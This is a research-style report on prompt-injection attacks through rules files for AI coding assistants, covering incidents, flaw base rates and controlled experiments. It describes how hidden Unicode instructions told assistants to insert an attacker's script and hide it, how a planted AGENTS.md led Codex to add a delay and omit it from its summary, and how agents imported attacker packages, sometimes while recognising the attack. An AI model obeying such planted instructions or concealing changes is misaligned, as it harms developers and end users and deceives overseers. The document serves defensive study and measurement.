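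The trick relies on Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Some characters are invisible and control how the text around them is displayed. A zero-width joiner combines its neighbours into one symbol, as in many emoji, and bidirectional markers set the reading direction where a text mixes English with Arabic or Hebrew. An attacker can use a run of invisible characters as a code for ordinary letters. The model receives these characters and can work out the message, though a person reading the file can't see them. When Pillar did its research, the characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve pull requests, including those that add rules to public collections.

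Text hidden this way is easy to find with a program that checks character numbers, and a developer who discovers it has good reason to suspect an attack. An insecure rule in plain words is easier for a person to see but could pass for bad advice.

The hidden text presented the script as a security requirement and told the assistant not to mention it. The script tag was visible in the generated file, and the page was so short that a developer who read the code would probably have noticed it. The attack therefore depended on giving the developer no reason to look.

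Pillar did not report how many attempts it made, so the demonstration gives no success rate. One successful run is good evidence that the file caused the line, because an assistant asked for a bare page would be very unlikely to include the attacker's address by chance. One missing login check would be much weaker evidence, because an assistant is more likely to leave that out without a malicious file. The request was easy to exploit, since a new page has no existing code that the extra line could contradict.

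Karliner lists further harms that the technique might cause, none of which Pillar demonstrated. A malicious rule could lead an assistant to use weak cryptography, write login checks with subtle bypasses, or leave input unvalidated. A rule about good debugging practice could lead to code that sends out environment variables, database credentials, API keys or users' data, much like the unsafe error report in the previous section. The list doesn't include hardcoded credentials or disabled security headers. Karliner's warning that the attack could affect millions of end users is therefore an extrapolation from one kind of script tag in two products.

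### How vendors and incident databases treated the case

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor answered on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to that position on 8 March after Pillar had sent more detail. Pillar reported the problem to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, however, GitHub added a warning on github.com for files that contain hidden Unicode text.

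In their responses, the vendors treat a rules file much like any other code that a developer brings into a project and should check first. That is reasonable when people can read the text, but if the file contains hidden characters, a developer can read all of it and still not know what is in it. Developers can still review the generated code, but Karliner argues that people tend to trust a computer's suggestions and examine them too little.

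GitHub's warning partly helps people who read the file on its website, but not those who open a copy in an editor that shows no such warning. A plainly worded insecure rule won't trigger the warning.

Two public databases classify the case differently. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels the Pillar case an "Exercise", as it does other demonstrations by researchers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants*, classifies the same case as an "AI Incident" with "direct and realized" harm and lists real estate among the affected industries. The monitor marks this reasoning as AI-generated and not representative of the OECD's official views. Karliner's report describes no victim, so MITRE's label fits better.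 A count of incidents in the OECD's data would include this demonstration.

Even MITRE's entry can be misread, because it describes one hypothetical step in the past tense. In its list of steps, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Rules File Backdoor*, the researchers "could have uploaded" the file to a public collection, and users "then pulled" the poisoned version. The final step, harm to the people who use the software, again describes what the code "could" contain.

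MITRE's other label, "Incident", covers what attackers made, as opposed to what researchers staged, whether or not the attack worked. One example is a malware sample named Skynet that contained a message for AI malware detectors. The researchers who found the sample couldn't get the message to work on the models they tried.

### A dependency that rewrote the rules

In Pillar's demonstration, the poisoned file was already in the project. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how a package can put one there. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, set up a small Go program that printed "Hello, World!" and used a library the team had made malicious. The developer asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".

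When Codex's environment built the program, the library ran and wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project folder. It did this only when it detected Codex, so a developer who tried the library on an ordinary machine would have noticed nothing. The file contained instructions to make the program wait five minutes before doing anything else and to leave this out of all summaries. Codex inserted the delay, along with a comment asking any AI summarising the change not to mention it, and the summary of the pull request left it out. The file also contained an instruction to ignore the developer's request, and the greeting in the finished code that NVIDIA prints is still "Hello, World!".

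The injected instructions did change the generated code, though a five-minute delay is not one of the four flaws. It makes a program unusable for a while but doesn't give an outsider access. As with Pillar, no success rate is given. The agent had no internet access, which would have made it harder for a malicious command to send data out but didn't stop Codex from adding a line of code.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI concluded on 19 August that it added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because a malicious library can already run code and could have delayed the program by itself. Involving the agent still helps the attacker, because the delay becomes part of the project's own source code, where it remains after someone removes the library and appears as the developer's own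 change. OpenAI also asked whether the diff showed the change. It showed both the delay and the comment, but NVIDIA replied that manual review of diffs has limits.

Other demonstrations have made the agent do something harmful during the session, without needing it to write insecure code. Backslash Security used an AGENTS.md file to get Codex to collect credentials while it finished the developer's task. The company reports that its specific attack text no longer works, but that Codex's safety checks still depend on the mode it runs in. Backslash advises against using the unsupervised mode on other people's projects. Prompt Security showed an AGENTS.md file that made the agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, email internal data to an outsider.

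### Rules files from real attackers

The Hacker News (2026) reported a campaign, code-named TrapDoor, in which attackers published more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the public libraries for JavaScript, Python and Rust code. The earliest activity was on the evening of 22 May. Socket, a security company that analysed the packages, found that they targeted developers in cryptocurrency and AI. The packages could steal cryptocurrency wallets, keys for remote servers and cloud accounts, browser data and environment variables. Several of the npm packages also checked whether the AWS and GitHub tokens they found were valid.

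TrapDoor's operators also planted malicious .cursorrules and CLAUDE.md files and sent pull requests to well-known AI projects. The files contained instructions to run commands on the developer's machine, not to write insecure code.

It is hard to tell how much the rules files contributed to the thefts. Socket describes the packages as stealing the credentials, which they can do as soon as their code runs, whether or not the developer uses an assistant. OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026), again AI-generated, instead presents the manipulation of Claude and Cursor as enabling the theft. A developer who had both a malicious package and a poisoned rules file could have lost the same secrets even if the assistant ignored the file, so the thefts don't show how often assistants obeyed the planted files.

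The second report began when Forever Security, which monitors coding agents for its customers, stopped an agent on one computer from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the user's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The 13 KB file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that the company published the case on 22 October 2026.

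Nobody knew how the file got into the Downloads folder, but the researchers assume that a browser saved it from a compromised website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Websites can often save a file there without a click. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that protection. About half of Forever's customers run an agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on their machines.

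Forever then replayed the customer's file in an isolated virtual machine. In more than 90% of attempts, whatever the task, Codex added a new entry to its own settings and then installed the package. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects would also have run the attacker's command.

The researchers wrote their own file for Claude Code, intended to make the agent send its traffic through their server and so reveal the user's login token. Claude Code followed it about half the time. TechRadar also attributes token theft to the file on the customer's machine, but Help Net Security makes clear that this was the researchers' own test. The attack that Forever actually found tried to get a package installed, and the company's software blocked it before it did meaningful damage.

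If the agent had added function-color to the packages that a project ships with, the software could have been flawed, as in the package substitution described in the previous section. Here the agent installed the package for its own use, so the victim would have been the developer.

Attackers have also planted other kinds of files that coding tools trust. Google Cloud describes a tasks.json file in a project's .cursor folder that made the user's machine download and run code when someone opened the project. Security engines failed to detect it for several days. Code Insight, a tool from the file-scanning service VirusTotal, flagged it because of what its settings would do, and an analyst at Mandiant, Google's security firm, verified that it was malicious. The file holds editor settings, so the attack doesn't depend on whether a model follows an instruction. In another case, a public project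 had a harmless README but also files with instructions for agents to run a command before they answered. The command copied the user's prompt to an outside database.

In July 2025, someone added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, the VS Code extension for Amazon's coding assistant. According to MITRE, the code was meant to start an agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released it to users in version 1.84.0 and withdrew that version about a week later. The instructions were in the extension itself, not in a project's rules file.

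The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that an intruder used a stolen publishing token to release an altered version of the coding assistant Cline on 17 February 2026. People downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in eight hours, and it installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, that they hadn't asked for. Before the release, the researcher Adnan Khan had found that an attacker could steal Cline's tokens by hiding instructions in the title of a GitHub issue, which an AI agent read automatically. When the article was published, it was unclear whether the intruder had used this method. Even if so, the hidden instructions would have helped the intruder steal a token and release altered software, and no assistant would have written the flaw.

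### No confirmed case of a flaw in shipped software

None of these reports documents a confirmed case of a rules file putting an authentication bypass, a hardcoded credential, data-sending code or a disabled security header into software that went into use, though a less prominent report may. The closest evidence is Pillar's script tag, which researchers produced on a test page.

One possible reason is that commands are more useful to attackers. A command can steal a developer's keys within minutes. An instruction to write flawed login pages helps the attacker only if a developer asks for a login page, accepts the code and puts it online, and the attacker then finds the site.

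Such attacks may also have happened unseen. Forever's software reacted because the package was already known to be malicious, and its researchers say that blocking such packages is routine. They looked further only because the instruction had come from an unusual place. A page that lacks a login check does not trigger such an alarm, and whoever finds it later has little reason to suspect the rules file, because an injected flaw is hard to tell from an accidental one. PromptRiskDB does not link the Pillar case to a CVE, an entry in the public register of product vulnerabilities. Later cases are also unlikely to appear in that register if vendors don't regard the behaviour as a vulnerability in their products.

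The reports can't settle which explanation is right because they cover only part of the path to a shipped flaw:

$$P(\text{shipped flaw}) = P(\text{planted}) \times P(\text{written} \mid \text{planted}) \times P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{written})$$

The first factor is the chance that a project has a malicious rules file, the second is the chance that an assistant then writes the flaw, and the third is the chance that the flaw gets past the developer and any checks. TrapDoor and the Forever case show that attackers do plant such files, so the first factor is above zero, but they can't be used to estimate it because nobody knows how many projects contain undetected malicious files. Socket's count of 34 packages measures the attackers' effort, and the number of developers who encountered a poisoned rules file could be much larger or smaller.

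Forever's figure of more than 90% resembles the second factor, but it applies to an installation, with Codex already working in the folder that contained the file. It does not estimate the chance that an assistant would leave out a login check, which only controlled experiments on generated code can do. Forever also sells protection against such attacks, and it chose the file to test because an agent had just tried to obey it. It probably would not have noticed a planted file that agents ignored.

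To confirm a case, investigators would need the rules file as it was when the assistant wrote the code, a record that the assistant wrote it, and the released version with the flaw. They would also need to run the same task several times without the suspicious instruction, as a baseline. A project that keeps its rules file in version control already has a copy of the file from that time. A file that comes from a dependency, as in NVIDIA's test, may never enter the project's history, in which case it is lost when someone deletes the folder that holds it.

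## How often the same flaws appear without an attacker

A single flaw is weaker evidence of a malicious rules file if coding assistants often produce the same flaw when nobody has tampered with the file. Researchers and security companies published several measurements of how often this happens in 2025 and 2026, but they counted different things, and many of the companies sell tools that find the flaws they counted.

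The broadest measurement comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that records what their coding agents do. The team ran the static analysis tool Semgrep on the project before and after every commit, and counted the warnings that appeared only afterwards. Commits written entirely by people added 0.12 warnings per 1,000 lines, and commits that people and agents wrote together added 0.15. "Vibe coding" commits, in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code, added 0.47, or about one warning in every 2,100 lines.

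The fourfold gap is weak evidence about the four flaws. One rule produced 33% of the warnings. It flags build scripts that load an outside component by a label its owner can later point at different code. A rule about file paths in JavaScript produced another 13%. The overall rate of 0.13 is so close to the human rate that vibe-coded commits can make up at most about 6% of the lines counted, so the highest rate is based on a small part of the data. About 16% of the sessions came from the project of the company that makes the recording tool.

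### Missing login checks

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 Python programming requests to seven tools based on models from around 2024. The requests came from a set that other researchers had designed to elicit common flaws. The team found 16 cases of missing authentication (CWE-306) among the 567 resulting pieces of code, a rate of under 3%. But only seven of the requests were likely to elicit this flaw, and if all 16 cases came from those, the rate for them was about a third. GitHub's static analysis tool CodeQL could not find the flaw, so the team used GPT-4o, even though it was also one of the tools under test.

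Newer agents usually add a login check when the developer asks for one. For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each build the same web application three times in each of two frameworks. The request stated which pages needed a valid login token. Claude Code's applications passed 94.4% of the tests on logins and sessions, and Codex's passed 80.6%. Some of those tests covered things other than login checks, such as duplicate registrations, so a failed test did not always mean that a login check could be bypassed.

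Subtler bypasses do occur. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test in which Claude, Codex and Gemini agents each built a web application and a game. Codex's finished web application still had a way to bypass a temporary login token, and Claude's had a flaw that let someone switch off two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

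Tenzai, which makes an AI hacking agent, had five coding agents build three applications each. In an abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026), its researchers report 70 flaws, each verified by a person. (SecurityWeek's article *Vibe Coding Tested* gives 69.) The researchers found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting, but the agents did badly at authorization, which controls what a user may do after logging in. A rules file could attack authorization too, but the number of authorization failures doesn't measure how often agents leave out logins.

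Counts of exposed applications are larger and harder to interpret. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security company RedAccess found 380,000 publicly reachable applications and other items built with four popular AI app platforms, and about 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, citing WIRED, reports more than 5,000 applications with essentially no authentication and close to 2,000 that seemed to expose private data. Neither article shows how often login checks are missing, because RedAccess started from applications that were already public. Replit and Wix, the owner of Base44, replied that users can choose to make an application public. Some platforms made applications public by default, so the exposure on those platforms may come from a setting and not the generated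 code.

### Hardcoded credentials

The largest count comes from GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked credentials. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the company scanned 1.94 billion public commits from 2025 and found 28.65 million secrets. It gives a leak rate of 1.5% for all commits and 3.2% for commits that list Claude Code as a co-author. These rates probably measure secrets per 100 commits rather than the share of commits with at least one secret, because dividing total secrets by total commits also gives 1.5%.

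The yearly figure for Claude Code is higher than any of the monthly ones, which is impossible for an average. The monthly figures peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fall to 13 in December, about the same as for commits by people alone. Most of the Claude Code commits came in the second half of the year, many of them after the rate had started to fall, so the average should be below the peak. The report doesn't explain the difference. Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as other commits for much of the year, so the gap per line of code was probably small even in August, when its rate was 2.4 times the human one.

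The co-author label shows that Claude Code took part in a commit, but the developer may have pasted in the leaked key. GitGuardian ultimately attributes the leaks to human decisions.

GitGuardian's filter deliberately drops some test and dummy credentials, so it probably misses many weak fallback keys like "changeme". Invicti, which sells a scanner for web applications, looked for such keys in *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025). A researcher had various models write 20,656 web applications and found the word "supersecretkey" in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. The most common secrets differed by model, and GPT-5's most common signing secret was "supersecretjwt". The share of applications with any guessable secret must be higher, since 5.7% covers only one word, although some of the matches may be sample settings that the person installing the program should replace.

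The same researcher checked a few dozen of the most serious static analysis warnings by hand and found that only a handful were real. Other counts of unchecked warnings may also overstate the number of real flaws. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), Semgrep produced 853 warnings on 675 pull requests that AI agents had written. Hardcoded credentials accounted for 48 of the warnings, so at most about 7% of the pull requests had such a warning.

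Morkonda and colleagues counted 82 hardcoded credentials in their 567 pieces of code. The choice of tool makes a large difference, as Gemini's code had 24, IBM watsonx's had 21 and Amazon CodeWhisperer's had none. The wording of the request also matters. Static scanners found no hardcoded secrets in the 12 applications that Ong and Vikati had agents build, but the requests told the agents to read the signing secret from an environment variable and to make the program stop if it was missing. In the test that Help Net Security covers, all three agents' games had a hardcoded fallback for the signing secret.

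### Code that sends data out

This is the one flaw of the four without a good figure, since scanners can rarely tell a leak from ordinary traffic.

The nearest figure comes from *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which tested four models from 2024 on automatically generated requests that resemble those of ordinary developers. Of the code the models wrote, 4.24% contained a malicious web address. The researchers attribute this to scam sites in the training data. They designed the requests to expose this behaviour, so the rate for everyday requests may be much lower. An address in the code also doesn't mean that the program sends users' data there. The result still matters for attribution, because it shows that a malicious address can get into generated code without any attacker having touched the project.

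The most common flaw Morkonda and colleagues found was exposure of sensitive information, with 381 cases. About 69% of these involved Flask's debug mode, which gives visitors to a site a console for inspecting it. This is a serious leak, but someone has to visit the site to take the data, whereas exfiltrating code sends it out.

### Missing security headers

Nearly all the applications in the published tests lacked security headers. Ong and Vikati checked for Strict-Transport-Security, X-Frame-Options and X-Content-Type-Options, which stops browsers from guessing a file's type. None of the 12 applications had any of them, although the last request asked the agents to prepare the application for real use. Tenzai's researchers write that security headers were "nowhere to be found" in the 15 applications they tested.

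In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh et al. (2026) examined login code from Google Antigravity, Cursor, Copilot and Codex. Most of the outputs lacked the X-Content-Type-Options and Referrer-Policy headers. The latter limits what a site reveals about where a visitor came from. None of the outputs set a cross-origin policy, but leaving that unset is safe.

These tests are small and leave out any headers that a company sets outside the application. They measure headers that the agents never added, but none measures how often an agent removes or weakens a header that a project already has, which is what a malicious rule would have to cause in an established application.

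### What one flaw reveals about its cause

Bayes' rule shows how much a flaw should change an investigator's mind. Let $R$ mean that the project has a poisoned rules file that tells the assistant to leave out login checks, and $F$ the flaws that the investigator has found. Then

$$P(R \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(F \mid R)\,P(R) + P(F \mid \text{not } R)\,P(\text{not } R)}$$

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one project in 1,000 has such a file. With the file, the assistant leaves out the login check on 80% of new endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. Without it, the assistant forgets the check on 5%. An investigator who finds one endpoint without a check calculates

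$$P(R \mid F) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.001}{0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.6\%$$

Finding this flaw in a project makes it 16 times more likely that the project was attacked, but the flaw is still far more likely to be an accident. Most projects with the flaw had no malicious rules file, because such projects are so much more common than attacked ones.

Suppose all five of the project's new endpoints lack a check. If the omissions were independent, the chance of all five occurring in a clean project would be $0.05^5$, about one in three million. With a poisoned file it would be $0.8^5$, or 33%, and the probability that the file is poisoned would rise to 99.9%.

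Accidents are rarely independent, however. An assistant often copies the pattern of an existing endpoint, so one early omission can spread to all the later ones. The check may also be missing everywhere because a gateway handles logins or a well-meaning colleague wrote a bad rule. If such a shared cause removes the check from every endpoint in 1% of clean projects, and the total rate of missing checks is still 5%, the probability that the rules file is poisoned falls from 99.9% to about 3%.

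| What the investigator finds | Chance with a poisoned file | Chance without one | Probability of a poisoned file |
|---|---|---|---|
| One endpoint without a login check | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| Five out of five, if accidents are independent | 33% | 0.00003% | 99.9% |
| Five out of five, if 1% of clean projects have a shared cause | 33% | 1% | 3.2% |
| No security headers in a new application | 100% | 95% | 0.1% |

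Assistants may also be consistent in obeying instructions. Voria and colleagues found that agents tended to follow an instruction in every commit or in none. If the assistant in this example obeyed the malicious rule everywhere in 80% of poisoned projects, the third result would rise to only 7%. Repeated omissions are therefore good evidence of a common cause, but they don't show that the cause is an attack.

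The last row is the extreme case. Nearly every new application lacks security headers anyway, so their absence does not change the probability of an attack. The script tag in Pillar Security's demonstration is the opposite case, because an assistant would almost never add it on its own.

The published rates can't simply replace the invented 5%, because they vary with the framework. In the tests by Ong and Vikati, both agents met 92% to 96% of the stated requirements in FastAPI, a Python framework with many built-in protections, but on average 73% to 75% in Next.js, which leaves more to the programmer. The useful background rate is the one for the same assistant, framework and kind of request, and a team will usually have to measure it.

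### Traces that help settle the cause

The version history of the rules file is the cheapest place to start. With Git, the most common version control system, one command lists every recorded change to the file with its date and author:

```text
git log -p --follow -- AGENTS.md
```

If endpoints had login checks before someone added a certain line to the rules file but not afterwards, that line is a likely cause. A change of model or framework in the same week would make this less certain. The name of the line's author is less helpful, since an attacker may have used a stolen account. The file's version history also leaves out any personal or global rules on the developer's computer.

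Session logs can show what the assistant received. Baumann and colleagues collected logs that link each session to a commit and mark which lines the agent wrote and which a person wrote. The logs include the developer's requests, the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. An investigator can use such a log to tell whether the agent wrote the endpoint and whether the developer had asked for a public one. Few teams will have logs this complete unless they started recording before the incident. The logs also need protection because they can contain keys and passwords. Baumann and colleagues removed credentials from theirs before publishing them.

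The most direct evidence comes from regenerating the code. The investigator restores the project to its state before the flawed commit and gives the same assistant the same request several times, removing the suspicious line from the rules file for half of the runs. One run of each is not enough, because results vary even when the instructions stay the same. In three attempts at the same Next.js application, Claude Code passed between 60% and 92% of the tests.

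The number of runs needed depends on how strongly the file affects the code. If the assistant omits the check 80% of the time with the line and 5% without it, ten runs of each should be enough to show the difference, with about eight omissions against one or none. If the rates are 46% and 40%, the investigator needs just over 1,000 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The test also requires the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn by then.

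A clear result would show that the line causes the flaw. Judging whether someone planted the line on purpose is separate and depends on who added it, how it reached the project and how that person explains it.

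## Experiments with planted rules files

Researchers can measure how often a malicious rules file leads to flawed code by writing one themselves and comparing the same assistant's code with and without it. Two studies did this in October 2026. In one, general advice against safety checks had no consistent effect on the code. In the other, an instruction to use a specific package, the attacker's, led agents to import it in most attempts.

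### General advice against safety checks

Santos de Moura and colleagues worked with programs in C and C++, languages in which a missing check can let a program read or change memory it should not touch. This small function, written for illustration, shows the kind of flaw:

```c
/* Safe: refuses positions outside the list */
int read_item(const int *items, size_t count, size_t i) {
    if (i >= count) return -1;
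    return items[i];
}

/* Unsafe: reads whatever is stored at that position */
int read_item(const int *items, size_t count, size_t i) {
    return items[i];
}
```

Both versions give the same answer for any valid position. If the position is past the end of the list, the unsafe version reads other memory (CWE-125), which may hold private data. An engineer can still reasonably leave the check out if the calling code has already checked the position, because a second check adds clutter and takes a little time.

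The planted files turned this sometimes valid argument into a general rule. They presented defensive checks as bad practice, on the grounds that only the component that first receives data should validate it. The researchers had a language model draft two files for each of 12 CWE classes, then revised the drafts by hand. One version, of about 400 words, recommends leaving out the checks, and the other, of 600 to 700 words, insists on it.

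The tasks came from SecRepoBench, a benchmark that removes a piece of code from a real project and has the agent write the missing code. The team used 36 tasks, three per CWE class, from 15 projects. It tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode with either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each of the three setups did each task once without a rules file and once with each version of the malicious file. The developer's request stayed the same and did not mention security.

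The team then tested the agent's code for security and functionality. For the security test, they ran the code on an input that had once crashed the original project, using a sanitizer, a tool that reports illegal memory access. These inputs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to find bugs. The code counted as secure if it compiled and the sanitizer reported nothing. For the functional test, the code had to pass every project unit test that the developers' real fix passes.

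In the example above, a unit test would request valid items, and a crashing input would request one past the end. The unsafe function would pass the unit test but fail on the crashing input, which is the combination an attacker wants. The security test can't detect other kinds of flaws. Code that failed to compile or timed out also counted as not secure, so some of the "insecure" results may be broken programs that no developer would accept.

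The malicious files changed the share of secure code by between -8 and +6 percentage points, or at most three tasks, and four of the six changes were improvements. Neither version of the file made the code consistently less secure, and the forceful version was no more effective than the milder one. Between 80% and 92% of the code passed the functional test, with or without a malicious file.

### How many changes could be chance

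More individual results changed than the small net changes suggest. The team compared each agent's code for the same task with and without a malicious file, which gave 204 pairs. (Six tasks lacked a result for Qwen, mostly because of timeouts.) In 30 pairs, only one of the two pieces of code was secure. The secure code was written without the file in 15 of those pairs and with it in the other 15.

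A sign test shows how to read such numbers. It ignores the pairs in which both results are the same. If the file has no effect, each remaining pair is as likely to favour one side as the other, like a coin toss. The probability that all $n$ changes go in the same direction, whichever it is, is then

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

| Changed tasks, all in the same direction | Probability if the file has no effect |
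|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 3.1% |

Researchers usually treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Five or fewer changed tasks cannot meet this standard, even if all of them changed in the same direction, and six can meet it only if all of them did. An eight-to-two split also has a difference of six, but it is not significant because coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time.

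The study made six comparisons (three setups, each with two versions of the file), with 30 changes in total, an average of five each. A comparison with five changes could not have reached significance even if all five had been for the worse. With all six comparisons pooled, a split of 21 to 9 would have been significant, but the actual split was 15 to 15. The pooled test is only approximate because each result without a file appears in two pairs, so any chance variation in it counts twice.

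This null result does not rule out harm. The pooled counts give a 95% confidence interval for the average effect of roughly 5 points worse to 5 points better, and it should be a little wider because of the double counting. For a single comparison with 36 tasks and five changed outcomes, the interval is about 12 points either way. Detecting a true fall of 5 points with 80% probability would take about 460 independent pairs if one pair in seven continued to differ, but the whole benchmark has only 318 tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues plan to use all of them and to run each at least three times per condition.

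Repeating the runs would also help to explain the 30 changes. Agents give different answers to the same request, and the study never ran the same task twice without a file, so it is not known how many pairs would have differed anyway. If about one in seven would have, the files may have had no effect. If far fewer would have, the files did change the code, making it less secure in some projects and more secure in others. An agent might leave out a necessary check in one project because of the file, and in another treat the file as suspicious and check more carefully than usual.

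The researchers also plan to add a harmless rules file as a control, to separate the effect of malicious advice from that of having any file. This matters because the harmless file in Dhuri's experiment lowered Codex's score by about a third. Dhuri also looked for security-related bugs. Automatic checks flagged 31 places in the agents' code, but Dhuri reviewed them without knowing which condition each came from and judged all 31 to be false alarms. With no real bugs in either condition, all 56 pairs were ties, which left no data for a sign test.

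The fixes behind SecRepoBench are public, so the models may also have memorized the correct code in training. That would reduce their need for advice. However, only 13 of 313 pieces of code reproduced part of the original fix, and leaving out those tasks changed no result by more than 3 points.

### What the agents disclosed

A developer who reads only the agent's final message won't learn that a rules file shaped the code unless the message mentions it. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one task, it wrote secure code without the file and insecure code with it. With the file, its final message said it had followed CLAUDE.md in adding no extra checks, and warned that malformed input could still cause a memory error.

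With either model, OpenCode rarely mentioned the file in its final messages. It did so far more often in its reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers, which developers may never open. DeepSeek described the forceful version as an attack in its reasoning in a third of the sessions, but never described the milder version that way. Across the study, the reasoning in 18 sessions described the file as an attack, but the final message named the file in only four of them. Claude Code never called it an attack, although the researchers could see only a summary of its reasoning.

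Recognising the attack did not reliably lead to secure code. In the 18 sessions, three tasks that had produced secure code without a file now produced insecure code, and two changed from insecure to secure. In one of the three, DeepSeek described the file as an attempt to make it write unsafe code, decided to disregard it, and still wrote insecure code. With the milder file, it wrote insecure code for the same task without mentioning the file. The file may have influenced DeepSeek even after it decided to ignore the file, or the one secure result without the file may have been luck.

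Zhu and colleagues found a similar result in their experiment with malicious scripts. When they added security rules to the agent's instructions, it warned the developer more often, but the share of successful attacks did not clearly fall. The warning often came after the script had run.

### An instruction to import the attacker's package

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, tested a much more specific instruction, the package substitution described earlier. Their rules files directed the agent to use a substitute for a well-known Python package, such as the mathematics library NumPy. The attack is named after an older problem in which models "hallucinate", or make up, packages that don't exist.

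The researchers built harmless stand-ins for ten packages. Each worked like the original but also printed a message when a program used it, so successful attacks were easy to recognise. They kept the stand-ins in a private copy of Python's package library, where an agent could install them in the usual way. To write the instruction, they used a program that generated many versions and kept those that worked best on a test agent.

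They measured success in two ways. The first counts programs that import the attacker's package:

$$\text{Imported} = \frac{\text{tasks where the code imports the attacker's package}}{\text{tasks where the agent normally imports the real one}}$$

The second also requires the finished program to run and set off the planted behaviour:

$$\text{Imported and run} = \frac{\text{tasks where the program runs and the planted code executes}}{\text{tasks where the normal program imports the real package and runs}}$$

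Both measures leave out tasks in which the agent would not have used the package anyway. The baseline is zero because without the instruction no agent would import a package with the stand-in's made-up name.

In the main test, the agents wrote short programs from scratch. Their code imported the attacker's package in 79% of tasks and also ran it in 68%, averaged over five packages and five openly available models running in the agent OpenHands. These figures are for agents in automatic modes, where no developer confirms each step.

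The instruction also worked on agents that the researchers had not used to develop it. The table shows averages over the five packages, with the lowest and highest package values in brackets.

| Agent | Model | Imported | Imported and run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% (31–59%) | 43% (31–58%) |
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 84% (69–98%) | 83% (66–98%) |
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | 88% (81–96%) | 87% (79–93%) |
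| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83% (75–94%) | 49% (29–63%) |

Claude Code was the most resistant of the four agents but still imported the package in almost half the tasks. An attacker could therefore plant malicious instructions in a publicly shared rules file without knowing which agent a developer uses.

Wang and colleagues found that, with the same agent, models that were better at programming tended to follow the instruction more often. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, imported the package in 23% to 50% of tasks, depending on the package, while the much larger Qwen3-Instruct-235B did so in at least 89%. The researchers attribute this to better instruction-following, which is also what makes rules files useful. More popular packages were harder to replace, possibly because they appeared so often in the training data.

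The attack succeeded much less often when the agents had to change existing projects. On RefactorBench, a set of tasks that require coordinated edits to several files, the code imported the attacker's package in 8 of 43 tasks (18.6%) and ran it in 7 (16.3%). With so few tasks, the true import rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 33%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the instruction has less influence when the agent also reads a lot of project code. But their comparison also changed the packages involved, and they had developed the instruction on short programs. Existing files may already import the real package, which would give the agent an example to copy. Still, the result shows that 79% is a poor estimate for everyday work on an established project.

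### Claude Code's 87 sessions

For one package, NumPy, Wang and colleagues read the full records of all 87 Claude Code sessions.

| What Claude Code did | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction and cited it as a requirement | 22 | 25% |
| Followed it without mentioning it | 2 | 2% |
| Recognised it as an attack and followed it anyway | 3 | 3% |
| Imported the attacker's package, then went back to NumPy when the import failed | 33 | 38% |
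| Refused because the instruction looked suspicious | 16 | 18% |
| Used NumPy without mentioning the instruction | 11 | 13% |

The attack succeeded in the first three groups, which make up 27 sessions, or 31%. In the 33 sessions of the fourth group, the agent wrote the attacker's import into the code, ran the program and got an error because the package was not installed. It could have installed the package but went back to NumPy.

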